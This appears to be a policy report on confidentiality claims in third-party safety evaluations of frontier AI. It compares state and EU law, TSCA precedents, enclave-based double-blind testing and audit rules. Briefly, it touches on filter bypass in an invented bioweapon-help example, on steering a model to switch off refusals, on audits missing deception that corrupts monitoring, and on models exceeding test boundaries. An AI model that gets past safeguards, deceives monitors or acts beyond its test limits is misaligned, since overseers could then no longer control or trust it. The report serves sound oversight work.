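The Federal Reserve had a better argument for hiding its stress-test models, because it was keeping them from the banks it tested. A developer that joins the federal programme presumably has to know what it is agreeing to, so secrecy mainly keeps the framework from everyone else. The government has good reason to hide the questions it uses to test whether a model can design a weapon, and some of the seven pages may reveal such methods. But that doesn't seem to justify withholding every line, including any that set out who decides, how long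 a review lasts or what happens if a model fails. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

### The clauses side by side

The table compares these rules with the chemical law, TSCA, before and after its reform in 2016.

| Law | Who receives the information | What the public may not see | Must the company give reasons? | Who checks them? | Who keeps the full text? | When does secrecy end? | Cost of a false claim |
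|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA before 2016 | EPA | Whatever the company marked, unless EPA objected | Often only if EPA asked | EPA, rarely | EPA | Usually never | None |
| TSCA since 2016 | EPA | Confidential information, but little from safety studies | Yes, for most claims | EPA: all claims to the identity of marketed chemicals, at least 25% of most others | EPA | After ten years for most new claims, unless renewed | Usually only the loss of secrecy |
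| California's SB 53 | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal risks | Trade secrets and security or safety details; all incident and internal-risk reports | Yes, for redactions, as far as secrecy allows | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | The developer, for five years | No date | Up to $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | The public; the Department of Financial Services for incidents and internal risks | The same grounds for redaction as in California | Yes, for redactions | No routine check in the Act; the department can make rules | The developer, for five years | No date | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
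| EU AI Act | The Commission, mostly on request; the public for a summary of training material | Confidential information that the Commission obtains | No | The Commission can investigate | The developer; the Commission once it has obtained a copy | No date | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for misleading the Commission |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The AI Office; the public for some summaries | Sensitive commercial and security details | No | The AI Office can compare the versions | The developer and the AI Office | No date | No separate penalty |
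| US federal framework (voluntary) | The federal government | The framework itself | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Like the reformed TSCA, the two state laws require reasons for confidentiality claims, but those reasons go largely unchecked, as under the old TSCA. The state laws are weaker than either version in one respect, because EPA always had the full document and could return to it years later. California lets a developer destroy the unredacted text after five years, while the redaction in the published version never expires, so it may become impossible to establish whether the claim was justified.

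The lack of expiry dates for confidentiality claims is odd in this industry. A developer may replace a model within a year, so a test that revealed something about its training could soon be of little use to a competitor. Protection for the name of a chemical did have a limit, though ten years was a long one.

### How much can count as a trade secret

Both states allow redactions for trade secrets, so the effect of their laws depends heavily on how much that term covers. Hattingh argues that almost anything inside an AI company could qualify if the company guards it and rivals would value it. Examples include a model's design, training data and computing power, research ideas, and the hidden instructions a developer gives its model. Even the fact that a company has achieved a particular ability, or is trying to, might be a trade secret if knowing it would help a rival.

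The laws can let developers withhold safety tests too. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents a very efficient testing procedure, which a competitor could copy after learning only the basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the entire procedure. Readers would know that the model had passed a test but not whether the test was any good, even though the developer had made no false claim.

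To prove a trade secret in court, a company must identify the particular information, show how it protected the secret and explain why a rival would value it. A developer that redacts a page under SB 53 does not have to prove any of this unless the attorney general sues, so in practice it can rely on the law's broad definition of a trade secret.

### What developers have published

The redactions METR checked were in reports that Anthropic had volunteered for outside review. Another California statute, Assembly Bill 2013, provides evidence of how developers respond when disclosure is compulsory. Since January 2026 it has required them to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop their generative AI systems, covering 12 topics such as the data's sources, its approximate size and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material.

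Developers could protect themselves under this law by describing their data vaguely, without blacking anything out. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, including public material, data from partners and information from users. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, also names only broad groups. An artist could not learn from either summary whether a particular drawing was in the data.

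As of January, California's attorney general had not begun to enforce the law or issued guidance on how much detail it requires, according to Sokhansanj (2026) in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. Popular AI reports that the state's justice department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the law. If the state accepts very general summaries, developers are unlikely to have to reveal secrets, but readers will have little to examine.

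The same danger exists under SB 53. A large developer writes its own framework and summaries, and the redaction rules apply only to text it wrote and then removed. A company that describes its tests in two vague sentences has nothing to redact, so it doesn't have to justify any redactions or retain an unredacted version.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California over Assembly Bill 2013 on 29 December 2025 and published its brief disclosure the next day. It argued that fuller compliance would destroy its trade secrets, and that the state would thereby take its property without compensation. It also argued that the law violated its freedom of speech and was too vague.

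In one version of the property argument, forcing a company to publish a trade secret is always a taking; in the other, it is a taking if it defeats the company's reasonable expectations. Sokhansanj notes that the law covers models released since 2022, which could help xAI because a company that built a model before the law existed could not have planned for it. But after the law passed in September 2024, developers knew they would have to publish something.

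On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. As PPC Land (2026) describes the order, he accepted that xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement and was entitled to sue. But xAI had written mostly about what AI companies in general might lose. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or much larger than its competitors', or that its methods of cleaning data were distinctive.

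According to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026), the judge accepted that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets. xAI therefore lost for lack of detail, and it might do better with specific evidence. But it would have to identify the secrets, at least to the judge, and show that a high-level summary would reveal them. That is harder to show because OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries without suing.

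The judge found xAI's argument about speech more persuasive, seeing a "distinct possibility", though not a likelihood, that it would win. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which states may regulate more freely than political opinion, but the evidence did not yet show whether California had demanded more than it needed. If xAI eventually wins on this ground, the ruling could also threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act, even though both let developers redact trade secrets.

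xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) presents a brief supporting the law, on the ground that the public needs to know more about AI systems and that the duty does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The trial court has paused its proceedings, and developers must still publish the summaries.

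So far, the property argument has not excused xAI from publishing anything. Other courts have been more receptive to it. Hattingh recounts that in 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a state law that would have let officials publish tobacco products' ingredients where this could reduce risks to health. Nobody had promised the tobacco company secrecy, but the court found that the company could reasonably expect it because American law had traditionally allowed it.

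Hattingh worries that the new AI laws will create a similar expectation. If states let developers redact every trade secret for years, a developer could later argue that it had invested in reliance on that right. Sokhansanj calls the redaction clause a "safety valve" because a law that lets companies redact their secrets is less likely to lose a case like xAI's. Both are probably right, so the clause helps protect the present laws in court but would make a stricter future law easier to challenge.

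California also does not grant a licence in return for data, whereas EPA did in the Monsanto case. The state could say that market access is the benefit, but Hattingh regards that as only arguable.

### The case for broad redaction

AI developers often have better reasons for secrecy than chemical companies had. A report on whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may need to describe the questions that drew out a dangerous answer. An account of how a developer's filters work can help someone evade them. Publishing such details may harm people outside the company. Even Hattingh, who wants stricter limits on trade-secret claims, thinks it appropriate to allow redactions for public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

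Commercial secrets can also matter more than they seem. xAI argues that rivals would learn which data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. A training or testing method may have cost a great deal to develop, and if it were disclosed, a competitor could copy it without buying or analysing the product.

A generous right to redact may lead developers to write fuller documents. If a company could not black out a sensitive paragraph, its lawyers would probably tell it to leave the paragraph out, and readers would never know. The attorney general can ask about a visible redaction. California's legislature also concluded that publishing incident reports could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident, which is a real danger while a weakness remains unfixed.

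These reasons are much weaker for withholding information from an official who can store it securely. California already trusts its Office of Emergency Services with reports on the risks of unreleased models. The office must protect the reports from intruders and limit access to staff who need to know. It could handle the redacted pages of a safety framework the same way.

SB 53 also gives trade secrets the same protection as instructions for a weapon. A developer may redact either when necessary to keep it secret, even if the trade secret is the only evidence that a safeguard works. A law could instead protect dangerous details fully but require a developer that wants to redact a trade secret to show why its commercial interest should outweigh the public's need to judge the risk.

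## Letting inspectors in without giving the secret away

An inspector can examine a secret in a place where copying it is hard, and leave with only the findings. For an AI model, that place can be a room or a specially protected computer. Laws that allow redaction are written as if the only choices were to give an outsider the secret or withhold it.

### Rooms, premises and vetted staff

The pesticide industry proposed supervised reading rooms for its safety studies in 1982, and GSK's remote screen for the Study 329 patient forms was an electronic version of the same idea. Inspectors who work on a developer's premises, as METR's did at OpenAI, can also question staff and look at working systems. A developer may run background checks on the inspectors.

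These precautions address a real risk of leaks. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, 2026). If the researchers had worked on Meta's own computers, they would have had no copies that could leak.

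But the company that owns the room sets its hours and can watch what the inspector does there. That is a problem for an evaluator whose test questions are also secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on them. Protected computing is meant to keep both sides' secrets.

### A computer that proves what it is running

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a "glass-box" design that combines sealed hardware, a standard interface for reading a model's internal signals, and a controlled way to release results. The design is meant to find problems that questioning a model can miss, such as dangerous knowledge that the developer tried to remove but only suppressed.

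The sealed hardware is an enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory with keys held inside the chip, so that even the machine's owner cannot read the contents. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how a developer and an evaluator who do not fully trust each other can share one:

1. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts it.
2. The chip calculates a hash of the software it has loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software at all. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed statement is an attestation.
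3. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If they differ, it sends nothing.
4. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it, both encrypted on the way. The evaluator uploads its questions and its own code.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret passages, but the blacked-out code can then use only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
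6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever party they agreed on.

The fingerprint is useful only if the evaluator knows which software it identifies. Ideally, anyone can rebuild that software from public source code and get the same fingerprint.

Hardware can identify the model in the same way. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes a model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, and signs the result. An evaluator could later use the signed hash to show exactly which file it had tested, without having had a copy.

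### Reading the model's internal signals

In the glass-box design, the evaluator would see how the model works on a question as well as its answer, but would never receive the weights. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has published a design that allows four kinds of reading, which McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, list:

| Technique | What the evaluator does |
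|---|---|
| Activation capture | Records the numbers that each layer of the model computes as it reads and writes |
| Representation steering | Changes some of those numbers to see how the answer changes |
| Expert-routing analysis | Sees which of the model's specialised parts handle a given question |
| Input gradients | Measures which parts of the question most affect the answer |

If a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, for example, an evaluator who can steer its internal state might be able to switch off the refusal and find out whether the model has that knowledge.

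*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* calls the sealed hardware ready for production but says the interface still has to be built and tested. The interface is therefore the least developed part, although it would let an evaluator learn the most about a model.

### How much can leak through the exit

The controlled exit limits what an evaluator can take away. A daily cap on volume can make copying the whole model very slow. A model with 744 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 744 gigabytes. As a rough illustration, if the evaluator could take out 10 megabytes of results a day (an invented limit), copying the model would take 74,400 days, or just over 200 years.

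Raw internal signals would use up that allowance quickly. A model with 80 layers, each producing 6,000 two-byte numbers per word, generates nearly a megabyte for every word. The evaluator could export the signals for about ten words a day, so it would have to analyse them inside the enclave and export only conclusions, such as the share of questions on which the model was hiding something.

But many trade secrets are much smaller than a model. A description of a new training method may fit on one page, and a single yes or no may reveal whether a developer uses a certain design. A volume limit can't protect these secrets, so someone also has to check the content of the results. A competitor could also train an imitation on the model's answers. This would take far less data than a full copy of the model. Hurel and colleagues count this as a form of theft that is possible even for someone who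 can only ask the model questions.

### The first trials

In August 2026 Google announced a test that *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes as the first double-blind evaluation of a company's private model. An earlier trial, in 2024, used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

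This time Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model already on sale. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, supplied questions on weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers that no model had processed before. Staff at AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set of private questions. The setup hid the model's weights from the evaluators and the questions from Google.

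Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this protection had gaps. Google's software for running Gemini contained private components that were too hard to replace for the trial, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

The enclave was also in Google's cloud. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that users of an enclave must still trust the cloud provider to guard the hardware against physical attack. Here the provider was Google, the company the evaluators were hiding their questions from. There is no sign that Google tried to read the questions, but the arrangement required more trust in Google than "double-blind" suggests. Renting the machine from another company would have helped the evaluators, but Google would then have had to trust that company with its weights.

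The evaluators in the trial also only sent questions and read answers, as black-box testers do. The trial was good evidence that two organisations can keep their secrets from each other during a test, but it did not try out the glass-box interface.

Enclaves do not stop every attack either. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications but still adds significant protection. Developers with very valuable weights will probably want contracts and guarded buildings as well.

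### What sealed hardware costs in speed

Pour Demain tested the deeper kind of access on GLM-5.1, an openly available model of about 744 billion parameters, using an inspection tool from the UK AI Security Institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the sealed computers, report that the enclave slowed the work by 33–38%. Their more detailed figures give 33.4% for GLM-5.1, so the 38% apparently comes from another model, to which these timings seem to belong:

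| How the model runs | Ordinary computer | Enclave | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds | 11% |
| In slow mode, without the inspection tool | 1.589 seconds | 2.114 seconds | 33% |
| In slow mode, with the inspection tool | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds | 38% |

The slow mode is the main cause. Normally the software records the long series of instructions needed to produce a word, then replays it with a single command. The inspection tool has to copy out numbers as each layer runs. A replay would skip this copying, so the tool turns recording off. The main processor must then send each instruction to the graphics chip separately, and an enclave has to encrypt that traffic.

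The percentage doesn't include most of the delay. Slow mode took about 3.5 times as long as normal even on an ordinary computer, and nearly five times as long in the enclave (2.168 seconds instead of 0.445). At that rate, a one-day test would take almost five days. That is most of the week that some evaluators have had with a model, but well within the 20 working days suggested in the EU's code. McCann-Sayles and Verma think that running only the inspected layers in slow mode would recover some of the time, but nobody has yet adapted the tool for this.

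Sealed hardware reduces performance only slightly when nobody looks inside the model. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss of a few per cent on newer chips. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026) reports 5–7% for a model of 744 billion parameters. McCann-Sayles and Verma report a similar loss for GLM-5.1 running normally.

### RUSI's framework

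Hurel and colleagues try to match precautions to risks in a report published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with Google's support. They consulted 39 experts, including evaluators and staff of AI companies, and found that developers restrict access for fear of leaks and decide each request ad hoc, which leaves evaluators without the information they need.

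RUSI's matrix rates how much each kind of access adds to dangers such as theft, tampering and accidental exposure. Permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk overall, while asking it questions carries some of the least. A developer can therefore require an enclave for work on the weights but not for every test. The report says the two sides share an interest in "limiting the attack surface without limiting the evaluation surface". It opposes blanket restrictions and says secure access should make evaluation possible.

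This advice is sensible, and it weakens the case of a developer that cites security to refuse a safety-critical test altogether. But the ratings are expert judgements, some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of the examples did not arise from evaluations. The closest example is the LLaMA leak, and in that case Meta had given researchers a copy of the model to keep.

Some of RUSI's precautions could also weaken a test. RUSI suggests that developers review the pattern of an evaluator's queries to catch anyone trying to copy the model, but a developer that does this may learn what the evaluator is testing for. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it is hard to trust evaluators to be independent if they have no privacy of their own. Software inside an enclave could perhaps check for suspicious queries without showing them to the developer,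 but both sides would have to agree on the software beforehand.

### What the hardware cannot check

An attestation can prove that the enclave ran a file with a certain fingerprint, but not that the public uses the same file. A developer could submit a more cautious version of its model, or change the model a week after the test. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that partly solves this problem by publishing signed test results in a public registry, so that users can check whether they are using the system that passed. For that to work, the developer would have to run its public service on attested hardware too.

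Company documents are harder to check than models. A fingerprint can show that nobody has altered a risk report since the company uploaded it, but the report may have been false or incomplete to begin with. Industrial Bio-Test's invented results would have had valid fingerprints, and an enclave would not have revealed the brain studies that pesticide companies left out of their EU applications. A proposal on the forum LessWrong, *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, would put an AI model in the sealed computer to examine private information for an auditor. One reader objected that a company could too easily tamper with the data, and suggested connecting the box to the company's data centre so that the box could make many queries itself. That would make faking harder but also expose much more of the company.

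Even with this hardware, people still choose which tests to run. In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, code runs only if both sides approve it, so a developer can block a test by withholding approval. Whoever started the enclave can also switch it off. The attestation would cover only the tests that ran, so it would not show which ones the developer had refused.

A sealed computer also does not control what anyone publishes. Trask and colleagues cite one developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and published the best. A sealed computer could have certified all 27 scores as genuine, and readers would still have seen only one. Their own paper does not report how Gemini scored, which is reasonable in a paper about the method, but it means readers learn nothing about the model's safety.

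### When the locked room causes the delay

A secure room can slow an inspection even if everyone acts in good faith. EPA's strict handling of chemical files discouraged its own staff from using them, and GSK's remote screen limited how much the Study 329 researchers could check. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay evaluations in enclaves more than computing speed does. A developer that wanted to stall could use caution as a pretext for querying every line of an evaluator's code.

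But the realistic alternative to a locked room has often been no access at all. The Study 329 researchers used that awkward screen to find suicidal behaviour that the journal article had missed. METR's staff could not have investigated OpenAI's agents by reading a redacted summary off site. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports wide academic agreement that secure facilities can allow deeper scrutiny with limited loss of security, but also that practice falls short of what is possible.

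Nobody has yet shown that an enclave persuaded a developer to open its model's internals to an outsider by making it safe to do so, or compared how long the same evaluation takes inside and outside an enclave. OpenMined and Pour Demain put a proposal for a European pilot on the programme of a Brussels event in November 2026, with staff from the EU's AI Office on the panel. Such a pilot could supply this evidence if it recorded how long each approval took and which tests the developer refused.

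## Rules that would keep a claim from emptying an evaluation

Even a thorough evaluation can be useless to outsiders if the developer may keep the important parts confidential. The failures with chemicals, pesticides, drugs, aircraft and bank tests each suggest a rule. The table grades the evidence for eleven of these rules. "Strong" means results changed, or a court ruled, where an authority applied the rule. "Fair" means the rule worked in a few cases or as part of a package, and "weak" means the support is mostly argument.

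| Rule | Failure it answers | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer can never claim certain facts: which model, what result, what it refused | Companies warned EPA about chemicals without publicly naming them | The Toxics Release Inventory allowed claims for one item only and drew 23 on 70,000 forms | Fair |
| Each claim comes with reasons and a senior signature | Companies ticked a box | Claims rose after EPA stopped asking for reasons, but were already common | Weak alone |
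| Someone other than the developer reviews claims | EPA challenged about 14 claims a year | Companies gave way on every study EPA challenged in 1990–91; since 2016 EPA has rejected claims in 4,210 cases | Strong |
| Information comes out if the review is late | More than 7,000 cases were waiting at EPA | No regulator in the record has tried it on disputed claims | Weak |
| The public can see a list of what is missing | Companies left 9 of 35 brain studies out of EU files | Researchers found the gaps by comparing two sets of files | Fair |
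| Claims expire | Most old TSCA claims never ended | The first ten-year limits ran out only in June 2026 | Weak so far |
| False claims bring a penalty | TSCA had none | The Inventory had penalties and few claims, but also other strict rules | Fair |
| The evaluator may publish its conclusion and say whether redactions change it | Roche's contract would have silenced Cochrane's reviewers | METR has done this with Anthropic's reports | Fair |
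| The evaluator may go straight to the regulator | Boeing misled the FAA | Illinois officials found apparent violations once they could read EPA's files | Weak |
| The terms come before the data | A promise of secrecy in 1972 exposed the government to compensation claims | The Supreme Court's *Monsanto* ruling | Strong |
| The developer does not see the test questions | OpenAI could see most of FrontierMath | Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused them | Weak |

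A rule with a weak grade can still be worth including. Hiding the questions burdens an honest developer very little, so a good argument is enough to justify it. Automatic release could expose a real secret, so lawmakers should be more careful with it. The rules also depend on one another, since a penalty deters few companies if nobody reviews their claims.

### Facts that a developer could never claim

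To use a test result, a reader has to know which model the evaluator tested and with what settings, what the evaluator found, and what the developer refused to provide. The settings matter because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out, a new tool, a looser filter or different hidden instructions can change the risk while the underlying model stays the same.

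Developers already accept part of this rule. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments increasingly need to disclose: the system tested, its tools, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on validity. The list does not mention what the developer refused to provide.

A developer may have a good reason to hide the name of an unreleased model. The evaluator could then publish an identifier for the model and use it in every later report, as EPA does for chemicals whose names are secret.

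Refusals are harder to publish. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend that a developer give evaluators whatever they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell them the reason. They do not ask for a public list of refusals. Such a list could still protect secret models by naming only the kind of access refused, such as "filter logs". METR's rules for its staff also aim to protect secret models.

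### From claim to decision

The claims process could work as follows. The time limits are only illustrative.

1. The evaluator sends the developer its draft. Within ten working days, the developer marks the passages it wants removed, gives a reason for each, and has a senior executive sign the claims.
2. The evaluator publishes on the agreed date with the marked passages blacked out. The protected facts and the conclusion stay in.
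3. An outside reviewer decides each claim within 30 days.
4. If the reviewer is late, the developer receives ten days' notice, after which a commercial claim lapses. A claim that publication would be dangerous stays in force, but the regulator must take over the decision.
5. An approved commercial claim lasts a year. The developer can renew it with new reasons.

Publishing the report before the review ends removes most of the benefit of delay, because the developer can hold up a passage but not the whole report. The notice in step 4 gives a developer time to go to court to protect a real secret, as companies can under TSCA.

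The choice of reviewer matters more than the exact deadlines. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes to arbitration or, once one exists, to a standard-setting body. Charnock and colleagues would leave editorial control with the evaluator, which is quicker, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may concede too easily.

The reviewer also needs a narrow test for commercial claims. Charnock and colleagues describe a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that would let developers redact commercially sensitive material but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The limit on redacting unfavourable findings is valuable, but "commercially sensitive" could cover nearly as much as the wider class of confidential information under FOIA. A stricter test would require the developer to explain what a competitor could do with the passage, much as TSCA requires companies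 to show likely harm to their competitive position.

A penalty should apply when the person who signed knew the claim was false or did not bother to check. Developers will sometimes be wrong about what counts as a trade secret, and punishing honest mistakes would encourage them to write vaguer documents.

### What the evaluator may say, and to whom

The terms of METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face break-in were weaker than its reassuring statement about redactions suggests. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. Readers therefore depended on OpenAI's restraint as well as the evaluators' honesty.

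SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm, has published stricter rules for its own work. Developers may read a report in advance and point out confidential business information, but they may not remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio indicates whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. It discloses which configurations it could test and says publicly when it considers its access insufficient.

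A statement about redactions should be specific enough for a buyer to use. From "The missing passage makes the safeguards look weaker than the published text suggests," a buyer learns how the redaction affects the published account, even though the passage stays secret. "Some redactions are material" is too vague, because the buyer can't tell what the redactions concern or whether they make the product look better or worse.

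Some findings are too dangerous to publish, but the developer shouldn't be the only one to know about them because they are so serious. Charnock and colleagues recommend reporting them first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board, and eventually to a government body if the company has not dealt with them. This gives the company a fair chance to act, but if people could be in danger within days, the evaluator should be able to call the regulator immediately. The contract would have to permit this, and the developer would have to promise not to sue over work done in good faith within the agreed scope.

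The parties should settle these terms before the evaluator sees anything, because once the developer knows what the evaluator has found, it can bargain over the findings. Brundage and colleagues also want the terms to be standard, because developers could otherwise look for the most accommodating auditor.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect. SecureBio keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and checks whether models do suspiciously better on the tasks it has shared. It gives developers only overall scores, so they cannot tell which answers to improve, and it forbids them to train on any part of its tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST, the US standards agency, has also launched a programme that tests models on blind datasets.

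### Different access for different readers

Access can depend on who is asking:

| Reader | What they receive | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The conclusion, the facts nobody may claim and the list of missing passages | None |
| Researchers who want to re-analyse the results | Data and methods, without dangerous details | A promise not to use them commercially, but freedom to publish findings |
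| The evaluator | The systems, documents and staff it needs | Vetting, and work on the premises or in a sealed computer |
| The regulator and the developer's board | The full report, including every withheld passage | Secure storage |

Brundage and colleagues propose similar tiers, with the full report going to the board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. Their tiers omit the second row, which matters because re-analysis by outsiders exposed the problems with chlorpyrifos and Study 329. The promise should be narrower than the one EPA requires from readers of pesticide studies.

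Evaluators do not all need the same material. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides it into four kinds. Structural information includes policies and organisation charts, procedural information includes internal reports, operational information includes interviews and incident records, and technical information includes logs and code. Technical access gives the best evidence but carries the greatest security risk, so a developer could reserve its strictest checks for the few evaluators who need it.

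Brundage and colleagues also suggest dividing sensitive material among several auditors, so that a single leak reveals less. But some dangers may be apparent only when the parts are read together, so at least one lead auditor should be able to read everything.

### An invented test of biological help

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a new model, Heron 3, gives dangerous biological help. The evaluator asks 200 questions the developer has not seen. The model gives useful help on 120 of them with its safety filter off, and on 10 (5%) with the filter on. The evaluator also finds a way of wording requests that usually gets past the filter. It asks for the filter's logs to see whether anyone has already used this wording, and the developer refuses.

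The developer then claims that the model version, test method, score and safeguard details are confidential. Suppose first that the law works as TSCA did before 2016 and requires the developer to file the report with an agency.

| Claim | What the public sees under the old TSCA rules | Decision under the proposed rules | What the public sees then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | "A language model" | Refused | Heron 3, the build of 2 March, tested with and without its filter |
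| Test method | Nothing | Approved for a year for one prompting technique that the developer lent the evaluator; refused for the rest | 200 unpublished questions, with answers graded by biologists |
| Score | Nothing | Refused | Useful help on 120 questions without the filter and 10 with it |
| Safeguard details | Nothing | Approved until the developer fixes the weakness | One missing passage, with a statement that it makes the conclusion worse |

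Under the old rules, the score would not have qualified for secrecy, but the agency would probably never have challenged the claim. The agency would have kept all four facts in a locked file. The evaluator would have known them too, but its contract would have barred it from disclosing them. TSCA did not require the agency to question the evaluator, so the agency might never have heard about the refused logs.

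Under the proposed rules, the evaluator sends its full report directly to the agency, including the wording that defeats the filter and the developer's refusal to provide the filter logs. The evaluator publishes its conclusion that Heron 3 is safe only while the filter works and that the filter has a serious weakness. The public list also records that the developer refused access to the logs.

The score lets outsiders test the developer's advertising. A filter that stops help on 95% of dangerous questions sounds reassuring. But suppose someone tries 20 different requests, each with an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

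1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

This is only a rough guide because real attempts would not be fully independent, but nobody could make even a rough estimate without the score.

The public rightly still does not know how to defeat the filter, so it has to trust the agency to make the developer fix the weakness. Silicon Valley Bank's failure is a reason not to take that for granted. A public date for the next review of the confidentiality claim would at least let people see whether the problem was dragging on.

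### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues have published the most detailed proposal for auditing frontier AI. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves:

| Level | Length | Main access | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks | Several versions of the model, its chain of thought and a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
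| 2, moderate | Months | Also word probabilities, extensive documents and interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years | Also the model's internals, and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Unknown ways of cheating, and compromised hardware |

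In January 2026 they recommended level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if developers and funders invested soon. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report among the first level 1 audits. METR's later exercises inside Anthropic and OpenAI provided some level 2 access, but each lasted three weeks or less.

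The levels are useful because they show how much an auditor has had to take on trust, but a reader may learn far less than the auditor does. An auditor could spend three years inside a company at level 3, and the public could still receive a one-page summary. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company publish the summary and the auditor attest that it is fair. This is better than an unchecked summary, but the auditor is in a stronger position if it can publish its own.

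The next table compares their proposal with the recommendations of Charnock and colleagues and with SecureBio's rules. SecureBio's rules build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations.

| Rule | Brundage and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts nobody may claim | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Reasons and a signature for each claim | Reasons only | No | No |
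| Outside reviewer | Yes | No, the evaluator decides | No, the evaluator decides |
| Release if review is late | No | No | No |
| Public list of what is missing | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Expiry of claims | No | No | No |
| Penalty for false claims | No | No | No |
| Right to publish, and to say whether redactions matter | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Direct line to the regulator | In some cases | As a last resort | No |
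| Terms set in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secret test questions | Yes | No | Yes |

The AI proposals are strongest on access and evaluator independence. They cover in much less detail what happens to a confidentiality claim after a developer makes it, which is where chemical law failed for 40 years. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the system changes, but the secrecy around a finding can continue after it lapses, leaving readers with an outdated conclusion they cannot examine.

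They also propose that the auditor draw an adverse conclusion when a developer refuses access without a good reason. Financial auditors have a similar practice. The rule would discourage such refusals, but it would not punish a false confidentiality claim over material the auditor has already seen.

### Leaks, misuse and cost

Developers can fairly object that every additional reader might leak their secrets. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators working on the premises may come across secrets unrelated to their work. They suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from other projects, limiting what they take off site and making them wait before joining a competitor. Most of the rules proposed here do not add to the risk of leaks, because they concern what happens to information the evaluator already has.

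Testing can itself also be dangerous. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testers had reported incidents in which its models' activity went beyond the boundaries of a test. Some cybersecurity tests deliberately run models with weaker safeguards. The incidents justify checking how well evaluators can contain a model before they receive it, but they don't justify hiding the evaluators' findings.

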